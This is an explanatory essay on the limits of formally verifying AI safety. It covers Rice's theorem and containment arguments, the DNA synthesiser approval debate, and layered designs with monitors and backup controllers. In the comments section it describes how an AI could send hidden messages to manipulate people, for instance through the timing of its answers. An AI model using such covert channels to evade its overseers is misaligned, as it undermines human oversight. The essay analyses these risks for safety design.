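Even if people wrote a perfect definition of harm, a result from 1953 seems to show that they couldn't use it. Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no algorithm can check every program for "never harms a human". The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, which an algorithm can easily check.

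The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, illustrates the connection with a program of two steps:

1. Run program P.
2. Do something unsafe.

Suppose a program runs another program, P, and then does something harmful. If P itself is harmless, the whole program is unsafe exactly when P stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore decide whether any program P stops, which Turing proved impossible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) used this argument to conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine, because such a machine could run any program.

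But the theorem rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for *every* program. A checker can still answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know" and never be wrong when it gives a definite answer. Designers who run only the programs it calls safe will never run a harmful one, but they will reject some harmless ones, as they would with a cautious specification.

CSER points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement either, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, anyone can predict the behavior of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which doubts that people could contain a powerful AI, notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues applies only to arbitrary programs.

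Engineers can avoid having to verify arbitrary programs by writing programs that are easy to verify. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest building AI systems from parts that provably preserve the desired property. They also describe a filter that works with any model with a limited running time. The model proposes an output, and a "judge" function accepts or rejects it. If the judge rejects it, the system gives a default output that the judge always accepts. The system's final output therefore always satisfies the judge, whatever the model proposes. For the tea robot, the designers would still need a judge that recognises harm and a default action that is safe in every situation.

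Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this type of reply. They argued that verification works only for highly restricted programs, and that a superintelligence would need to take in the state of the whole world to help with epidemics or climate change. CSER answers that solving hard problems doesn't require running arbitrary programs. But the restriction would limit even today's software agents, which often download and run code, because a safe agent would have to refuse any code that came without a proof.

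In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that Melo and colleagues' approach works for only one fixed system at a time. A system that rewrites its own code keeps becoming a different system. He proves that, for certain ways of rewriting, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and that such systems are no longer general.

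This conclusion goes further than the theorem. Suppose each version of a program displays a number one higher than the version before, and the rule forbids displaying 5. A program that starts at 4 breaks the rule after one rewrite. A program that starts at 6 keeps changing forever, but a one-line proof shows that it never displays 5. The theorem rules out an algorithm that can settle the question for every starting program, but it still allows a proof about this one.

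Designers could therefore allow a system to rewrite itself, provided each rewrite comes with a proof that the new version still obeys the rule. Gumbau Mezquita argues that such requirements sacrifice generality. He is right that the system would have to give up improvements it could not prove safe, but Rice's theorem doesn't determine how many.

Computing time is a more practical obstacle. Großmann cites results showing that verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time needed probably grows exponentially with the network's size. He adds that these results don't make every system hard to verify. But both sides of the next dispute agree that nobody can usefully prove much about the billions of numbers inside the largest models.

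### The argument over DNA machines

A DNA synthesiser takes a sequence of letters and makes the corresponding strand of DNA. Biologists use these machines every day, but somebody could use one to make parts of a deadly virus. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that such machines should check a formal rule before they act, and their critics singled out this example.

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that the only way to predict precisely whether a new virus is harmful would be to simulate a whole human body, molecule by molecule, over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson concluded that people should not expect proof that a DNA synthesiser is safe, that a drone will never hurt anyone, or that a chatbot will never misinform.

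Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software testing tool with about a million users, agreed. He likes formal verification, but in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* he said that proving DNA safe would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Since somebody would still have to show that the world model matches the world, he would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

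Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed to calculate which sequences are harmless. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would refuse everything else:

G (synthesise(x) → approved(x))

A strand of 200 letters has 4²⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹²⁰, and the board would never have to consider most of them. The rule contains no biology and only requires the machine to check a digital signature. The hard engineering is making hardware that nobody can tamper with. Omohundro also wrote that formal methods do not magically find the rules for any safety property someone might want.

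His reply answers the demand for a simulated body, but it makes the guarantee much smaller. A proof would show that this machine makes only approved sequences. To conclude that nobody falls ill, one must also assume that the board made no mistakes, that attackers have no other machine, and that nobody can join several approved strands into something dangerous. Approvals can also go out of date. Großmann describes an AI system that improves a protein for use in a drug, which is harmless until a new pathogen appears that depends on a similar protein interaction.

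The institutions behind such a list also need improvement. In their October 2025 *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero asked the US government to release its updated framework for screening DNA orders.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defends a more ambitious check, which does use biology. She argues that to guarantee a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. Nobody needs to predict how often a patient will cough. With, say, 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, this means 30,000 simulations of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of one simulation of a body.

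This rule is cautious, and Ammann accepts that it would also forbid some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too. To permit more, she suggests building a store of antibodies that can neutralise each suspicious protein, and refusing only the sequences for which no antibody works. She acknowledges that this is too hard for current methods.

Her check answers part of Dickson's argument, because predicting an illness in detail is much harder than ruling out an infection. But it errs on the side of caution for only one kind of harm. A sequence can code for a bacterial toxin, or for a virus that kills crops, without helping any virus enter a human cell. The check would also have to treat even weak evidence as a sign of danger. The measles virus attaches to a cell with one protein and fuses with it using another, so a test that looked for a single protein that does both would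 miss it.

### The comments under Ammann's response

In a comment on the response, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He found it "risible" to claim that anyone could build world models both cautious enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. He also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the method is feasible, but about the most capable AI systems when arguing that it is important.

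Ammann had conceded that she did not think the method was promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. In response to the charge of irrelevance, she argues that securing such systems would leave both criminals and rogue AI with fewer ways to do great damage.

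Another commenter asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology. One answer in the discussion starts from Ammann's proposal for preventing hidden messages. Suppose a verifier proves that an AI system's solution is correct and that it is the *only* correct one. The system can then only give this solution or decline to answer, so each use conveys at most one bit of the system's own choosing. If people are safe from manipulation by fewer than *N* bits, they can safely use the system fewer than *N* times.

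The person who worked this out admitted that nobody knows *N*. The system could also send information through the timing of its answers. If people can distinguish 1,024 delays, each answer can carry up to 10 more bits. The method would also exclude much of what people want from an assistant, because most requests have many correct solutions. For example, there is no single correct way to comfort a resident whose sister has died.

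### Three ways to settle for less

One response is to narrow the task. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) mentions a conjecture that, for many tasks, even the shortest formal specification would exceed a million lines of code. The EU's AI Act is 144 pages long and still far from formal. A robot that only carries lidded cups from the kitchen to one armchair needs far fewer rules, but it can't fetch the resident's medicine, so someone else has to.

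Hatfield-Dodds doubts that narrow systems will stay narrow. If a tool can answer questions, a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying that out. Ammann hopes that people can quickly build many narrow applications and so cover a wide range of work. Großmann objects that safe parts may not make a safe whole, because harm can come from how systems, people and institutions interact. A small example is five devices that together drain the stairlift's battery.

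Another option is to specify only a few catastrophes. This works best when causing the catastrophe requires a machine that can check a rule, as making a synthetic virus requires a synthesiser. Turning a population against its neighbours doesn't require any particular machine, so there is no obvious place to put the check. This option also leaves scalds, floods and slow dependence to other safeguards.

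The remaining option is to treat the specification as one safeguard among several. Ammann describes a design in which a trusted backup controller stands by while a more capable one runs. The verifier only has to prove, about two steps ahead, that the backup could still return the system to safety. A monitor also checks for signs that the world model is wrong.

Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors, but remarked that they would be pointless if the designers really had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to promises of absolute safety, but a weaker one to a conditional guarantee, because the monitor then checks whether the conditions still hold. Anyone who chooses this option has to give up a single guaranteed figure for the risk, since several safeguards can fail for the same reason. One commenter, who works on the approach, thought "guaranteed safe" would then be the wrong name for it.

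### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Hatfield-Dodds supports using formal verification alongside other methods, and Ammann presents her approach as part of such a mix. Both want AI to help produce verified software, though Hatfield-Dodds doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Großmann rejects general guarantees for open-ended tasks, but accepted in November 2026 that designers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

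Part of the argument about software is now settled. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but to help with modelling and specification only when it was too late. AI systems have since written proofs for more than a hundred existing software libraries, so "vaporware" no longer fairly describes that part of the programme. But ARIA has moved away from physical systems, which has postponed the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for in the areas where he was most sceptical.

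They still disagree about whether anyone can build cautious models of living bodies and human behaviour that permit enough to be useful. Omohundro's list of approved sequences avoids that question by relying on a board of experts. Ammann's protein check would test whether such models are possible. A good first trial would be to run the check on known viruses and known harmless sequences and count how many of each it rejects.
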